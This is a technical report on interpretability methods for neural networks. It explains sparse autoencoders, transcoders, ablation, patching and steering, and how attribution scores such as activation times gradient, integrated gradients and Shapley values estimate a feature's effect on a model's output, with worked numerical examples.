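# Attribution Scores and Feature Clustering in Neural Network Interpretability

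## Features, and how researchers intervene on them

Attribution scores and feature clustering are two techniques from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A feature is a learned unit inside the network that is active on some inputs and inactive on most others. In a language model, one feature might be active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge and another on computer code that contains a bug. Researchers use attribution scores to estimate how much each feature's activity raised or lowered a particular output. They use clustering to group features by some measure of similarity.

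Researchers need a method for extracting features from a network before they can score or sort them. They also need a way to test claims about features, usually by changing the network's internal activity while it runs and observing the effect on the output.

### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes an activation vector for each token, a list of numbers that commonly has thousands of entries. The vector can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in that space combines the numbers in fixed proportions, such as two parts of the first to one part of the fifth.

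In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the main activation vector is the residual stream. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token by itself. Both add their results to the stream, so researchers can split a prediction into contributions from separate parts of the model, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026).

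A neuron is a single unit of the MLP that outputs one number. Many neurons respond to unrelated things, which makes them less useful to study than one might expect. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) gives the example of a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. It also describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network may represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons. The directions overlap a little, but only a few features are active at once, so the interference stays tolerable.

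Superposition is probably not the only reason neurons respond to mixtures. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules superposition out, and the neurons still responded to mixtures. They explain why with a toy case that has a single on/off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model gets A right and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss (the penalty for bad predictions) of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the ambiguous neuron.

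### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, researchers have to find the directions. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that they train on activation vectors recorded from one place in a model. The SAE's encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum:

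$$x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i + e(x)$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$ on this input, and $d_i$ is its decoder direction, the vector that the feature contributes when it is active. The bias $b$ is a constant vector, and the reconstruction error $e(x)$ is the part of the activation that the SAE does not reproduce. An SAE's dictionary is the full set of features it has learned. Zhang and colleagues put the typical dictionary size at 16 to 128 times the length of the activation vector.

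For example, suppose the activation vector is (2.0, 1.0) and the bias is zero. Feature A has direction (1, 0) and activation 1.5, feature B has direction (0.6, 0.8) and activation 1, and all other features in the dictionary are inactive. The reconstruction is 1.5 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.1, 0.8), which leaves a reconstruction error of (−0.1, 0.2).

To compute the activations, the encoder multiplies $x$ by a matrix of learned weights, adds a bias, and applies a selection rule that determines which features count as active. Three rules are common:

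- ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values as they are.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero.
- JumpReLU sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature.

Training pulls in two directions, because a sparser description is generally a less accurate one. With ReLU, the usual training objective is

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

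where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction and $\lambda$ sets the price of activity. The price has a side effect: it pushes every activation down, including those that ought to be large, and the underestimate carries over into any score computed from the activation. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this with TopK, which fixes the number of active features directly and needs no penalty. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, charged for the number of active features instead of their size. On the model Gemma 2 9B, their JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK at equal sparsity.

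Reconstruction error can substantially degrade a model's predictions. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 and replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions. The model's predictions were then only as good as those of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's training compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% on an older measure, which sets zero at the model's performance with the activation deleted. Deletion is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well, so the 10% figure is more informative.

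A good reconstruction does not show that an SAE has recovered the structure the model uses, because the training objective rewards accuracy and sparsity. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, stresses this distinction.

### Transcoders

An SAE is trained to reconstruct its input vector. A transcoder is trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, again as a sparse sum of decoder directions. The two can have identical architectures and differ only in their training target.

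In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) wanted to trace how one feature influences another across an MLP. With SAEs on either side of the MLP, the influence passes through many neurons, and a measurement on one sentence holds only for that sentence. For example, it may show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature without showing whether English surnames would do the same. A transcoder replaces the MLP and has far fewer active parts, so researchers can read some of the connection from its weights.

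Dunefsky and colleagues also inspected 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features without knowing which were which. They found a recognisable pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features, a gap too small to rank the two methods. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) provides better evidence, using a model whose MLP output is, by construction, a sum of a few known vectors. The transcoder's directions matched the true vectors better than the SAE's, with an average cosine similarity 52.6% higher. Ordinary MLPs are not sparse in this way, so the advantage may not fully carry over to them.

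SAEs still have one practical advantage over transcoders because researchers can train them directly on the residual stream, whereas a transcoder must imitate a particular component, as *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) acknowledges. A cross-layer transcoder reads one MLP's input and contributes to the outputs of that MLP and all later ones.

### Target outputs and gradients

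To find which features were responsible for an output, researchers have to express the output as a single number, called the target output. A language model ends by giving every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns the logits into probabilities. A common target output is the difference between two logits. For the unfinished text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", Templeton and colleagues used the logit of "sad" minus the logit of "happy".

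Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference more than the alternatives. Anything that raises both words' logits equally, such as a general tendency to name an emotion here, cancels out. The difference is also close to a linear function of the residual stream, so contributions from different parts of the model roughly add. Probabilities don't add this way, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. However, if a model strongly favours the wrong word, almost any damage to the model will pull the two logits together and look like an improvement, so each logit is worth checking separately.

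The gradient of the target output measures its sensitivity to small changes. It is a list with one entry for each number in the activation vector, and each entry is the rate at which the target output $F$ changes as that number changes. For a small change $\delta$ to the activation vector,

$$F(x+\delta) \approx F(x) + \nabla F(x)\cdot\delta$$

If the gradient is (0.3, −0.1), raising the first number by 0.01 raises the target output by about 0.003. One backward pass through the network gives the whole gradient and takes about as much compute as running the model. Because this is so little compute, most attribution scores multiply a feature's activation by the gradient along its direction. This approximates the effect of switching the feature off, but the approximation is reliable only for small changes, and switching a feature off can be a large one.

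### Ablation, patching and steering

The direct way to learn what a feature does is to change it and run the rest of the model. To move feature $i$ from its activation $f_i$ to a new value $f_i'$, researchers add the difference along its decoder direction:

$$x' = x + (f_i' - f_i)\,d_i$$

The rest of the activation vector stays the same, including the reconstruction error. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend this form because replacing $x$ with an edited reconstruction would also remove the error, so the measured effect would reflect both changes.

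**Ablation** sets the feature to a baseline, usually zero or its average over many inputs. In the two-number example, ablating feature A to zero turns (2.0, 1.0) into (0.5, 1.0). Templeton and colleagues ablated each active feature in the sentence about John, one at a time, and recorded the change in "sad" minus "happy". The two largest effects came from a feature for needing or wanting to be alone and a feature for sadness. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average a slightly more principled baseline, because zero has no special meaning for most activations. For an SAE feature, though, zero means the feature is off.

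**Patching** replaces an activation with the value it had on a different input. To find where a model handles the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", a researcher runs it on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one part at a time with its saved value, and checks whether the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris". Ablation disturbs everything the activation was carrying, perhaps including the language of the sentence, whereas patching in this example changes only the landmark. Copying from a normal run into a corrupted one tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary.

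**Steering** means adding or subtracting a feature's direction while the model runs, to see how the model's behaviour changes. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest observed activation at every token, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Turner and colleagues had already built steering directions without a dictionary in 2023, by subtracting a model's activations on one prompt from those on an opposing prompt.

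Steering produces vivid demonstrations, but it is weak evidence of how a model behaves without intervention. Templeton and colleagues usually had to push features beyond their observed range to get interesting results, and at around a hundred times the observed maximum the output became nonsense. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) found that its steering vectors were much larger than the changes that occur naturally in the models, and that steering at the natural scale had almost no effect. The bridge experiment is therefore good evidence that the feature can make the model talk about bridges, but much weaker evidence of the feature's role at ordinary strength.

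### From pixels to learned features

Attribution began with images. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) looked for the pixels that mattered to a classifier's score for a class such as "dog". They computed the gradient of the score with respect to every pixel and displayed its size as a picture, called a saliency map. The maps could be used to locate objects, even though the network had learned only from image labels, not marked locations. This approach had an error rate of 46.4% in a 2013 competition, compared with the winner's 29.9%. The maps were also noisy, and their bright pixels corresponded only roughly to the regions a person would pick out, as *SmoothGrad* (2017) illustrates with a picture of a gazelle. A later method, Grad-CAM, weighted the internal maps of a late layer by their gradients. This produced coarser maps that were more closely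 tied to the class in question.

In the older attribution literature, "features" usually means the inputs. For example, *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) uses "input features" for the pixels of an image. In this report, a feature is always an internal unit.

The internal units came from dictionary learning, an older branch of machine learning that describes data as sparse sums of learned parts. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues applied it to a one-layer language model, splitting 512 neurons into dictionaries of up to 131,072 features. Cunningham and colleagues obtained similar results at about the same time. In 2024, researchers trained much larger dictionaries, with up to 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet in May and 16 million for GPT-4 in June. Templeton and colleagues used the gradient method, which Simonyan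 and colleagues had applied to pixels, to rank features by their estimated effect on the next word. They also identified each feature's nearest neighbours by the angle between decoder directions. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, two other San Francisco landmarks, were close to the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

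## What an attribution score measures

An attribution score is an estimate of how much the target output would change if researchers ablated a feature by setting it to its baseline. They compute the estimate from the gradient, without running the model again.

### From ablation to the score

Suppose feature $i$ has activation $f_i$ and the researcher chooses a baseline $r_i$. Ablation adds $(r_i - f_i)\,d_i$ to the activation vector. The feature's exact contribution is the amount by which the target output falls:

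$$C_i = F(x) - F\big(x + (r_i - f_i)\,d_i\big)$$

The gradient approximation from the previous section, known as a first-order Taylor expansion, gives

$$F\big(x + (r_i - f_i)\,d_i\big) \approx F(x) + (r_i - f_i)\,\nabla F(x)\cdot d_i$$

Substituting this into the first equation cancels $F(x)$ and leaves the attribution score:

$$A_i = (f_i - r_i)\,\big(\nabla F(x)\cdot d_i\big)$$

The first factor is the feature's activation minus its baseline. The second is the gradient along the decoder direction, which is the rate at which the target output rises with the feature's activation. With a baseline of zero, the score is activation times gradient. The formula assumes that the rate is constant between the baseline and the activation. Integrated gradients avoids this assumption by averaging the gradient over that range, which takes more compute.

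The product is older than sparse autoencoders. Shrikumar and colleagues introduced it in 2017 for network inputs, according to the history in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026). Nanda's *Attribution Patching* applied the same approximation to patching experiments inside language models.

The approximation takes much less compute than the exact contribution, which requires a separate run of the model for every feature. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) typically uses a dictionary of 2 million features. Because the gradient $\nabla F(x)$ is the same for all features, the approximation needs only one backward pass, followed by a dot product and a multiplication for each score.

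Nanda estimated how much compute the gradient method saves for attention heads in GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 of them. Patching each head at each token of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. The gradient method takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which use about as much compute as four forward passes. That is roughly 30,000 times less than patching. For SAE features with a zero baseline, the method saves less compute than the dictionary size suggests, because inactive features have a score of exactly zero and don't need to be ablated. But even 300 active features per token would mean 30,000 ablations for a 100-token prompt.

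Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, recommends treating features with large scores as a shortlist to check by patching or ablation. Leaving out an important feature is then a worse error than including an unimportant one, because the follow-up checks test only the features on the shortlist.

### A worked example

Consider three features at one token. The gradient column gives the gradient along each feature's decoder direction.

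| Feature | Activation | Gradient | Score with zero baseline | Average activation | Score with average baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |

Feature 1 is the most active, but feature 2 has the largest score. Although feature 2 is half as active as feature 1, the target output is four times as sensitive to feature 2. Feature 3 has a negative score because its activity reduced the target output.

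A feature's attribution score depends on the baseline. Feature 1 is usually active at about 1.5, so with an average baseline only the extra 0.5 counts, and its score falls from 0.6 to 0.15. Feature 3 is at exactly its usual level, so its score becomes zero. It still lowers the target output on this input, but it does the same on a typical input.

A positive score has the opposite meaning when the target is a loss, because a loss falls as the model's prediction improves. If the gradients in the table were gradients of a loss, feature 2's score of 1.2 would mean that it had made the text less likely. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore negate the product, so that a positive score again means the feature made the text more likely. Authors also differ on whether to report the feature's contribution or the change from removing it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature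 Discovery Scores Identify?*, report the change, so feature 2 would score −1.2 under their convention.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing also define a feature's activation differently. For simplicity, they skip the SAE's encoder and use the projection of the whole activation vector onto the decoder direction, $x\cdot d_i$. In the two-number example from the previous section, feature A had an activation of 1.5, but the projection onto its direction is 2.0. The projection is 0.5 higher because feature B, which points partly the same way, adds 0.6 and the reconstruction error subtracts 0.1. A feature can therefore receive a score even when the encoder leaves it at zero.

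### Choosing the baseline

A zero baseline is suited to measuring what a feature's presence contributed. It gives credit to features that are active on nearly every input, such as those for ordinary English prose, if the target output depends on them. An average baseline removes most of that credit and picks out what is unusual about the input. It can also give a nonzero score to a feature that is off. For example, an inactive feature with an average activation of 0.4 and a gradient of 1 gets a score of −0.4.

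The baseline can also come from a second prompt, as in Nanda's original method. In one of his examples, GPT-2 Small should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". In the second prompt, "Mary" gives the bag and the right answer is "John". Activations before the changed name are identical in the two runs, so they score zero. The comparison also can't show how the model determines that a name should come next, because both prompts require one. This baseline gives a narrow explanation, and its usefulness depends on how well the researcher chose the second prompt.

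Nanda takes the gradient on the second prompt and estimates the effect of pasting in activations from the first. The formula above takes the gradient on the original input and estimates the effect of moving away from it. If the model were linear, the two estimates would agree. In a real network, the gradient differs between the two prompts, so the scores can differ too.

### Activation alone and gradient alone

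Ranking features by activation takes even less computation, since it needs no backward pass. Zhang and colleagues consider it a first screening tool, because a later layer may cancel a highly active feature. Guo and colleagues give an example from Gemma 2 9B, which completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating one feature barely changed this probability. Ablating another raised it to 0.403, even though this changed the activations only a quarter as much as the first ablation did. The gradient closely predicted both results. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the difference but doesn't show how common it is.

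Ranking by gradient alone has a different fault. If the table had a fourth feature with an activation of 0 and a gradient of 5, turning it on would raise the target output faster than turning up any other feature. But it did nothing on this input, so its score with a zero baseline is 0. According to Dupre la Tour and Mossing, the gradient identifies features that could cause an output, while attribution identifies features that did. The gradient is the better guide for choosing a feature to steer with. Because attribution identifies actual causes, they recommend computing it on text that the model itself produced. If a person or another model wrote the text, this model's features did not cause it to be written.

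### Direct and total effects

A feature in a middle layer can affect the output in two ways. Its decoder direction stays in the residual stream until the final step, where the model converts the stream into logits. Later layers also take the feature as input, which changes what they add to the stream. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) defines the direct effect as the change in output when one unit changes and all others keep their values. The total effect also includes changes in output that come through later layers.

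Direct logit attribution measures only the direct path. The last step of a language model gives each vocabulary token $a$ a vector $u_a$ and computes the token's logit as the dot product of $u_a$ with the final residual stream. The stream is a sum of contributions from all the earlier parts, so the logit is also a sum, as *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) sets out, if one ignores the normalisation step before the logits. For a feature and a logit difference between tokens $a$ and $b$, the direct contribution is

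$$f_i\,d_i\cdot(u_a - u_b)$$

The ordinary gradient runs back through all later layers, so activation times gradient approximates the total effect. Suppose feature 2's gradient of 1.2 consists of 0.2 from the direct path and 1.0 from later layers. Direct logit attribution would score it 0.2 and miss most of its influence. If feature 3's gradient of −0.8 consists of 0.3 from the direct path and −1.1 from later layers, direct logit attribution would score it 0.15, which has the wrong sign for its total effect. The two methods agree only when later layers contribute little to the feature's effect, as in the last layer.

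*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) studied how the language model Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions and measured the total effect of the 45 components with the highest direct effects. Their direct and total effects matched only loosely. The top two components by direct effect had much lower total effects, and one attention head had a large total effect that came mainly from its influence on other heads.

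Direct logit attribution remains attractive because it needs no gradient and produces readable lists of the words a feature promotes, but those lists can mislead. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) argues that when a component affects the output mainly through other components, its direct path shows a side effect, which researchers may mistake for its function. Many components matter because they determine which positions an attention head attends to, and a list of promoted words can't show this.

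Researchers sometimes want direct effects, for instance to draw links between one internal unit and the next. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which works with pieces of weight matrices instead of features, isolates these effects by blocking the gradient at every unit except the source.

### Choosing the target output

Gradients give another reason, besides those in the previous section, to prefer a logit difference to a probability. The derivative of a token's probability $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.999. A score based on this gradient would therefore be close to zero for a feature that drives a confident prediction. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses logits partly for this reason. Log-probabilities have a milder form of the problem, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that log-probabilities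 also fail to control for a change that boosts the right and wrong answers together.

An answer of several words has no single logit, so researchers usually accept log-probabilities there. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) adds up the log-probability of each token given the prompt and the tokens before it:

$$F = \sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid \text{prompt},\, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The answer stays fixed, and each score estimates how much a feature raised or lowered the probability of that exact wording. A feature can therefore score highly because it affects the phrasing. The scores do not show what the model would have written without the feature.

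A contrast between two outputs removes an irrelevant influence only if both outputs share it, so the choice of the second output substantially affects what the score measures. If we used "sad" minus "the" instead of "sad" minus "happy", the top features might well concern grammar.

For real mistakes, it is hard to find a suitable second word. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why small models preferred a wrong token to a right one on standard benchmarks. Four language models proposed the earliest token at which each answer went wrong, and people checked the proposals. The researchers kept a failure only if substituting an alternative token put the model back on a correct course and the logit difference was greater than 1. Only 17% of failures on GAIA2, a benchmark of long tasks for AI agents, met these conditions, compared with 41%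 on the mathematics benchmark MATH. The remaining cases are easier to interpret but may not be typical of the models' mistakes.

Researchers can also compare whole answers. Dupre la Tour and Mossing sampled pairs of answers to the same prompt, one with an unwanted behaviour and one without, and subtracted one answer's scores from the other's. The model processes the prompt before the answer, so the activations over the prompt are the same for both answers. Only the gradients differ, so the subtraction gives the same result as scoring the difference in log-probability between the answers.

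### Tokens and prompts

A feature has a separate activation at every token, and the target output has a separate gradient there. To estimate the effect of removing the feature from the whole prompt, researchers add up the scores:

$$A_i = \sum_t (f_{i,t} - r_i)\,\big(\nabla_t F\cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $f_{i,t}$ is the feature's activation at token $t$ and $\nabla_t F$ is the gradient with respect to the activation vector at that token. Looking only at the last token, where the model makes its prediction, can miss a lot. On GPT-2 and two Gemma models, Guo and colleagues found that about a third of the feature-task pairs they examined had a noticeable attribution score but a negligible predicted effect from a linear model that used only the last token. Almost all of these features were never active at that token.

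Attention heads often put much of their attention on the first token regardless of what the text is about, so this token needs separate treatment. Guo and colleagues leave it out. Tan and colleagues exclude it and other special tokens when they scale their scores, because these tokens often receive disproportionately large values.

Attribution scores can be added across tokens and across features in the same layer, but not across layers. As Nanda points out, the scores of two heads in layer 7 add up to the score for both, but this doesn't hold for a head in layer 7 and a head in layer 8. Part of the earlier head's effect may run through the later one, in which case the sum would count that part twice.

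Averaging over many prompts reduces the influence of accidental wording. In Nanda's example, GPT-2 Small has a fixed bias toward "John" over "Mary" of about 1 logit, a third of the total difference. Averaging over pairs of prompts with the names swapped cancels this bias.

Averaging a feature's attribution scores over prompts can give a different result from multiplying its average activation by its average gradient. Suppose a feature has activation 2 and gradient 1 on one prompt, and activation 0 and gradient −1 on another. With a zero baseline, the scores are 2 and 0, which average to 1. The average activation is 1 and the average gradient is 0, so their product is 0. Guo and colleagues write the averaged score as the product of the averages plus a covariance, which measures whether the feature tends to be active when the output is sensitive to it. The covariance was the larger term for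 a substantial share of their features. It matters most for features that are rarely active, and SAE training makes most features rarely active.

An average can also hide a feature that helps on half the prompts and hurts on the other half. Zhang and colleagues list the average of absolute scores as an alternative, which reveals such features but not the direction of their effect.

### From features back to input words

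A score for a feature leaves open which words in the prompt activated it. Researchers can trace this with the chain rule, the rule for differentiating one function inside another. They compute how strongly each input word affected each feature, multiply by the feature's effect on the target output, and add up over features:

$$W_t = \sum_i \big(\nabla F\cdot d_i\big)\left(\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial e_t}\cdot(e_t - \bar e)\right)$$

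The vector $e_t$ is the embedding of word $t$, the list of numbers the model starts with, and $\bar e$ is a baseline embedding. To keep the notation short, the formula treats each feature at each token as a separate item in the sum. Suppose one word accounts for 0.8 of feature 2's activation in the table, 0.5 of feature 3's and none of feature 1's. The word's score is 0.8 × 1.2 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.56. The score leaves out any influence that passes through the reconstruction error.

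Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability*, use a variant of this calculation on a language model that classifies patients with Alzheimer's disease. They replace the gradient in the formula above with each feature's attribution score. The resulting scores rank inputs by their connection to important features but don't divide up the output. They hoped that using SAE features would make explanations more stable, but in their test with two diagnoses, the two stability measures hardly changed with activation times gradient. Stability improved substantially only when they combined SAE features with another network trained to merge six attribution methods.

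A simpler approach is to spread a feature's score over the tokens where the feature is active. *Correcting Influence* (Yu, Ghosal and Gan, 2026) does this to find which words in a training example influenced a later prediction. The result is easy to display but harder to interpret, because attention has mixed information between tokens by the middle layers. For example, a sadness feature may be active at "feels" because of the word "alone" several tokens earlier.

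Attribution methods can also score words directly, without using features. *DeltaTrace* (2026) compares a prompt with a version in which some tokens are masked, then divides the change in the target score among those tokens so that their contributions add up to it. Tan and colleagues pass scores back layer by layer with rules adapted to each part of the transformer. In one of their cases, the prompt forbids commas and the small model Qwen3-0.6B writes one anyway. The word "commas" should count heavily against the comma, and it does in the larger Qwen3-4B but not in the small model. Across their cases, masking about two of the highest-scoring words was enough on average to turn the model away from its mistake.

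Word scores were much less useful for mathematics. In one problem, Qwen3-0.6B correctly wrote that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4 but then chose the wrong next digit. Tan and colleagues suspect that explaining this error would require tracing the calculation through individual neurons.

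## When the score and the real effect differ

An attribution score can mislead for two reasons. First, the linear estimate may be wrong, so that ablating the feature changes the target output by more or less than the score predicts. A better approximation or an actual ablation solves this problem. Second, when features depend on each other, their separate effects may not add up to the effect of removing them together, and no single division of the output among them is correct, even if researchers measure every ablation exactly.

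### Three small examples

Both problems occur even in toy functions with one or two features. In each example, $y$ is the target output, $h$, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are feature activations, and the baseline is zero.

Suppose $y = \min(h, 1)$, so the output rises with the feature's activation $h$ until it reaches 1 and then stays there (saturation). At $h = 2$ the gradient is 0, so the attribution score is 2 × 0 = 0. Yet ablating the feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, a real effect of 1. The score differs from the real effect because the gradient only measures how the output responds to small changes in $h$, and ablation is a large change.

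Suppose $y = h_1 h_2$ and both activations are 1. The gradient for each feature is 1, so each score is 1. Ablating either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each score matches the real effect. But the scores add up to 2 while the output is only 1, because the sum counts the whole output once for each feature.

Finally, suppose $y = \min(h_1 + h_2, 1)$, again with both activations at 1. Either feature alone produces the full output. Both gradients are 0, and ablating one feature changes nothing, so the scores are again correct, but ablating both lowers the output by 1. A researcher who tested the features one at a time would wrongly conclude that the output depended on neither.

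### Dividing the output among features

Integrated gradients and Shapley values are two standard ways to divide an output among features. Both divide the difference between the actual output and the output with every feature at its baseline.

Integrated gradients moves all the features together, in a straight line from their baselines to their actual activations, and averages the gradient along the way:

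$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (f_i - r_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial f_i}\big(r + t(f - r)\big)\,dt$$

Here $f$ and $r$ are the lists of all activations and baselines, and $t$ runs from 0 to 1. In the saturation example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is ½, and multiplying it by the activation of 2 gives 1, which is the real effect. In the product example, the gradient for $h_1$ equals $h_2$, which rises steadily from 0 to 1, so each feature gets ½. In the redundancy example, the sum $h_1 + h_2$ reaches 1 halfway along the path. The gradient is 1 before that point and 0 after it, so each feature again gets ½.

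Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Imagine starting with every feature at its baseline and switching the features to their actual activations one at a time. A feature's Shapley value is the amount the output rises when its turn comes, averaged over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v\big(P_{\pi,i}\cup\{i\}\big) - v\big(P_{\pi,i}\big)\Big]$$

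In this formula, $n$ is the number of features, $\pi$ is an order, $P_{\pi,i}$ is the set of features before $i$ in that order, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are on. In the product example, the first feature switched on adds 0 and the second adds 1. In the redundancy example, the first adds 1 and the second adds 0, so each feature averages ½ in both cases.

| Function | Score per feature | Effect of removing one | Effect of removing all | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
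|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(h, 1)$ at 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $h_1 h_2$ at (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ each | ½ each |
| $\min(h_1 + h_2, 1)$ at (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ each | ½ each |

An exact Shapley calculation needs the output for every subset of features. With 300 active features there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ subsets, so researchers have to approximate.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can divide the same output differently. For $y = h_1^2 h_2$ with both activations at 1, integrated gradients gives ⅔ to the first feature and ⅓ to the second, because the output is more sensitive to $h_1$ along the path. The Shapley values are ½ each, because the output stays at zero when only one feature is on. Both divisions add up to the full output, and no ablation could show that either one is right.

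### What the axioms require

Supporters of these methods usually defend them with axioms, which are conditions that a fair division should meet. The most important here is completeness (called efficiency in work on Shapley values), which requires the scores to add up to the difference between the actual output and the output at the baseline. Activation times gradient violates completeness. Its scores total 2 in the product example and 0 in the redundancy example, but the real difference is 1 in both.

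Completeness keeps the scores on the same scale as the output. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* sums the Shapley values for each physiological signal because averaging them would break completeness.

Integrated gradients also satisfies four other conditions. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* describes the first two, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed for deep networks:

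- **Sensitivity:** if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and give different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. A feature that the function doesn't depend on must get zero.
- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same scores, however differently they are built.
- **Linearity:** the scores for a sum of two functions must equal the sum of their separate scores.
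- **Symmetry:** features that play interchangeable roles must get equal scores if their activations and baselines are equal.

Activation times gradient fails the sensitivity condition in the saturation example. If a method may use only the outputs with each feature fully on or off, Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy completeness, linearity, symmetry and the zero-score rule. Integrated gradients also uses intermediate activations, so it can give different scores from Shapley values for $h_1^2 h_2$.

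A feature that scores ½ took part in producing the output, so it belongs on a shortlist, but the score can't be used to predict what an intervention will do. The features in the product and redundancy examples all score ½, but ablating one of them lowers the output by 1 in the product and leaves it unchanged in the redundant pair. A researcher planning an intervention needs to know which case applies, and can find out by ablating each feature alone and then both together.

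A narrower form of integrated gradients moves only one feature and leaves the others at their actual activations. The integral equals the exact effect of ablating that feature, which is 1 in the product example and 0 in the redundancy example. This form corrects the linear estimate but doesn't divide the output among the features. Papers use the same name for both forms, so readers need to check whether the other features move too.

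### Correcting the linear estimate

Researchers have tested corrections mainly on attention heads and neurons, using a second prompt as the baseline. A common test is indirect object identification, the John-and-Mary task from the previous section.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two common reasons why gradient scores miss important components. One is saturation inside attention heads. A head compares a query vector from the current token with key vectors from the current and earlier tokens, then converts the results into attention weights that add up to 1. When one weight is already close to 1, a small change in the query hardly affects it, although a different query might move the attention elsewhere. Their method, AtP\*, recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes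 less compute than two extra forward passes.

The other reason is that a component's direct effect can cancel its effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient estimates the indirect effect as −1.0, an error of about 11%, the score is 0 and the component drops out of the ranking. To reduce this problem, AtP\* repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute scores. Cancellation is then less likely to hide a component, but the result no longer shows whether the component raised or lowered the output.

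On the 12-billion-parameter model Pythia-12B, recalculating the attention weights produced most of the improvement for attention components. Blocking layers moved up three important neurons that the ordinary score had ranked far too low. Two of them had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which fits the cancellation explanation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths. Blocking helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to vary by prompt. They evaluated how quickly each method found the most important components, not how closely the scores matched the size of the effects.

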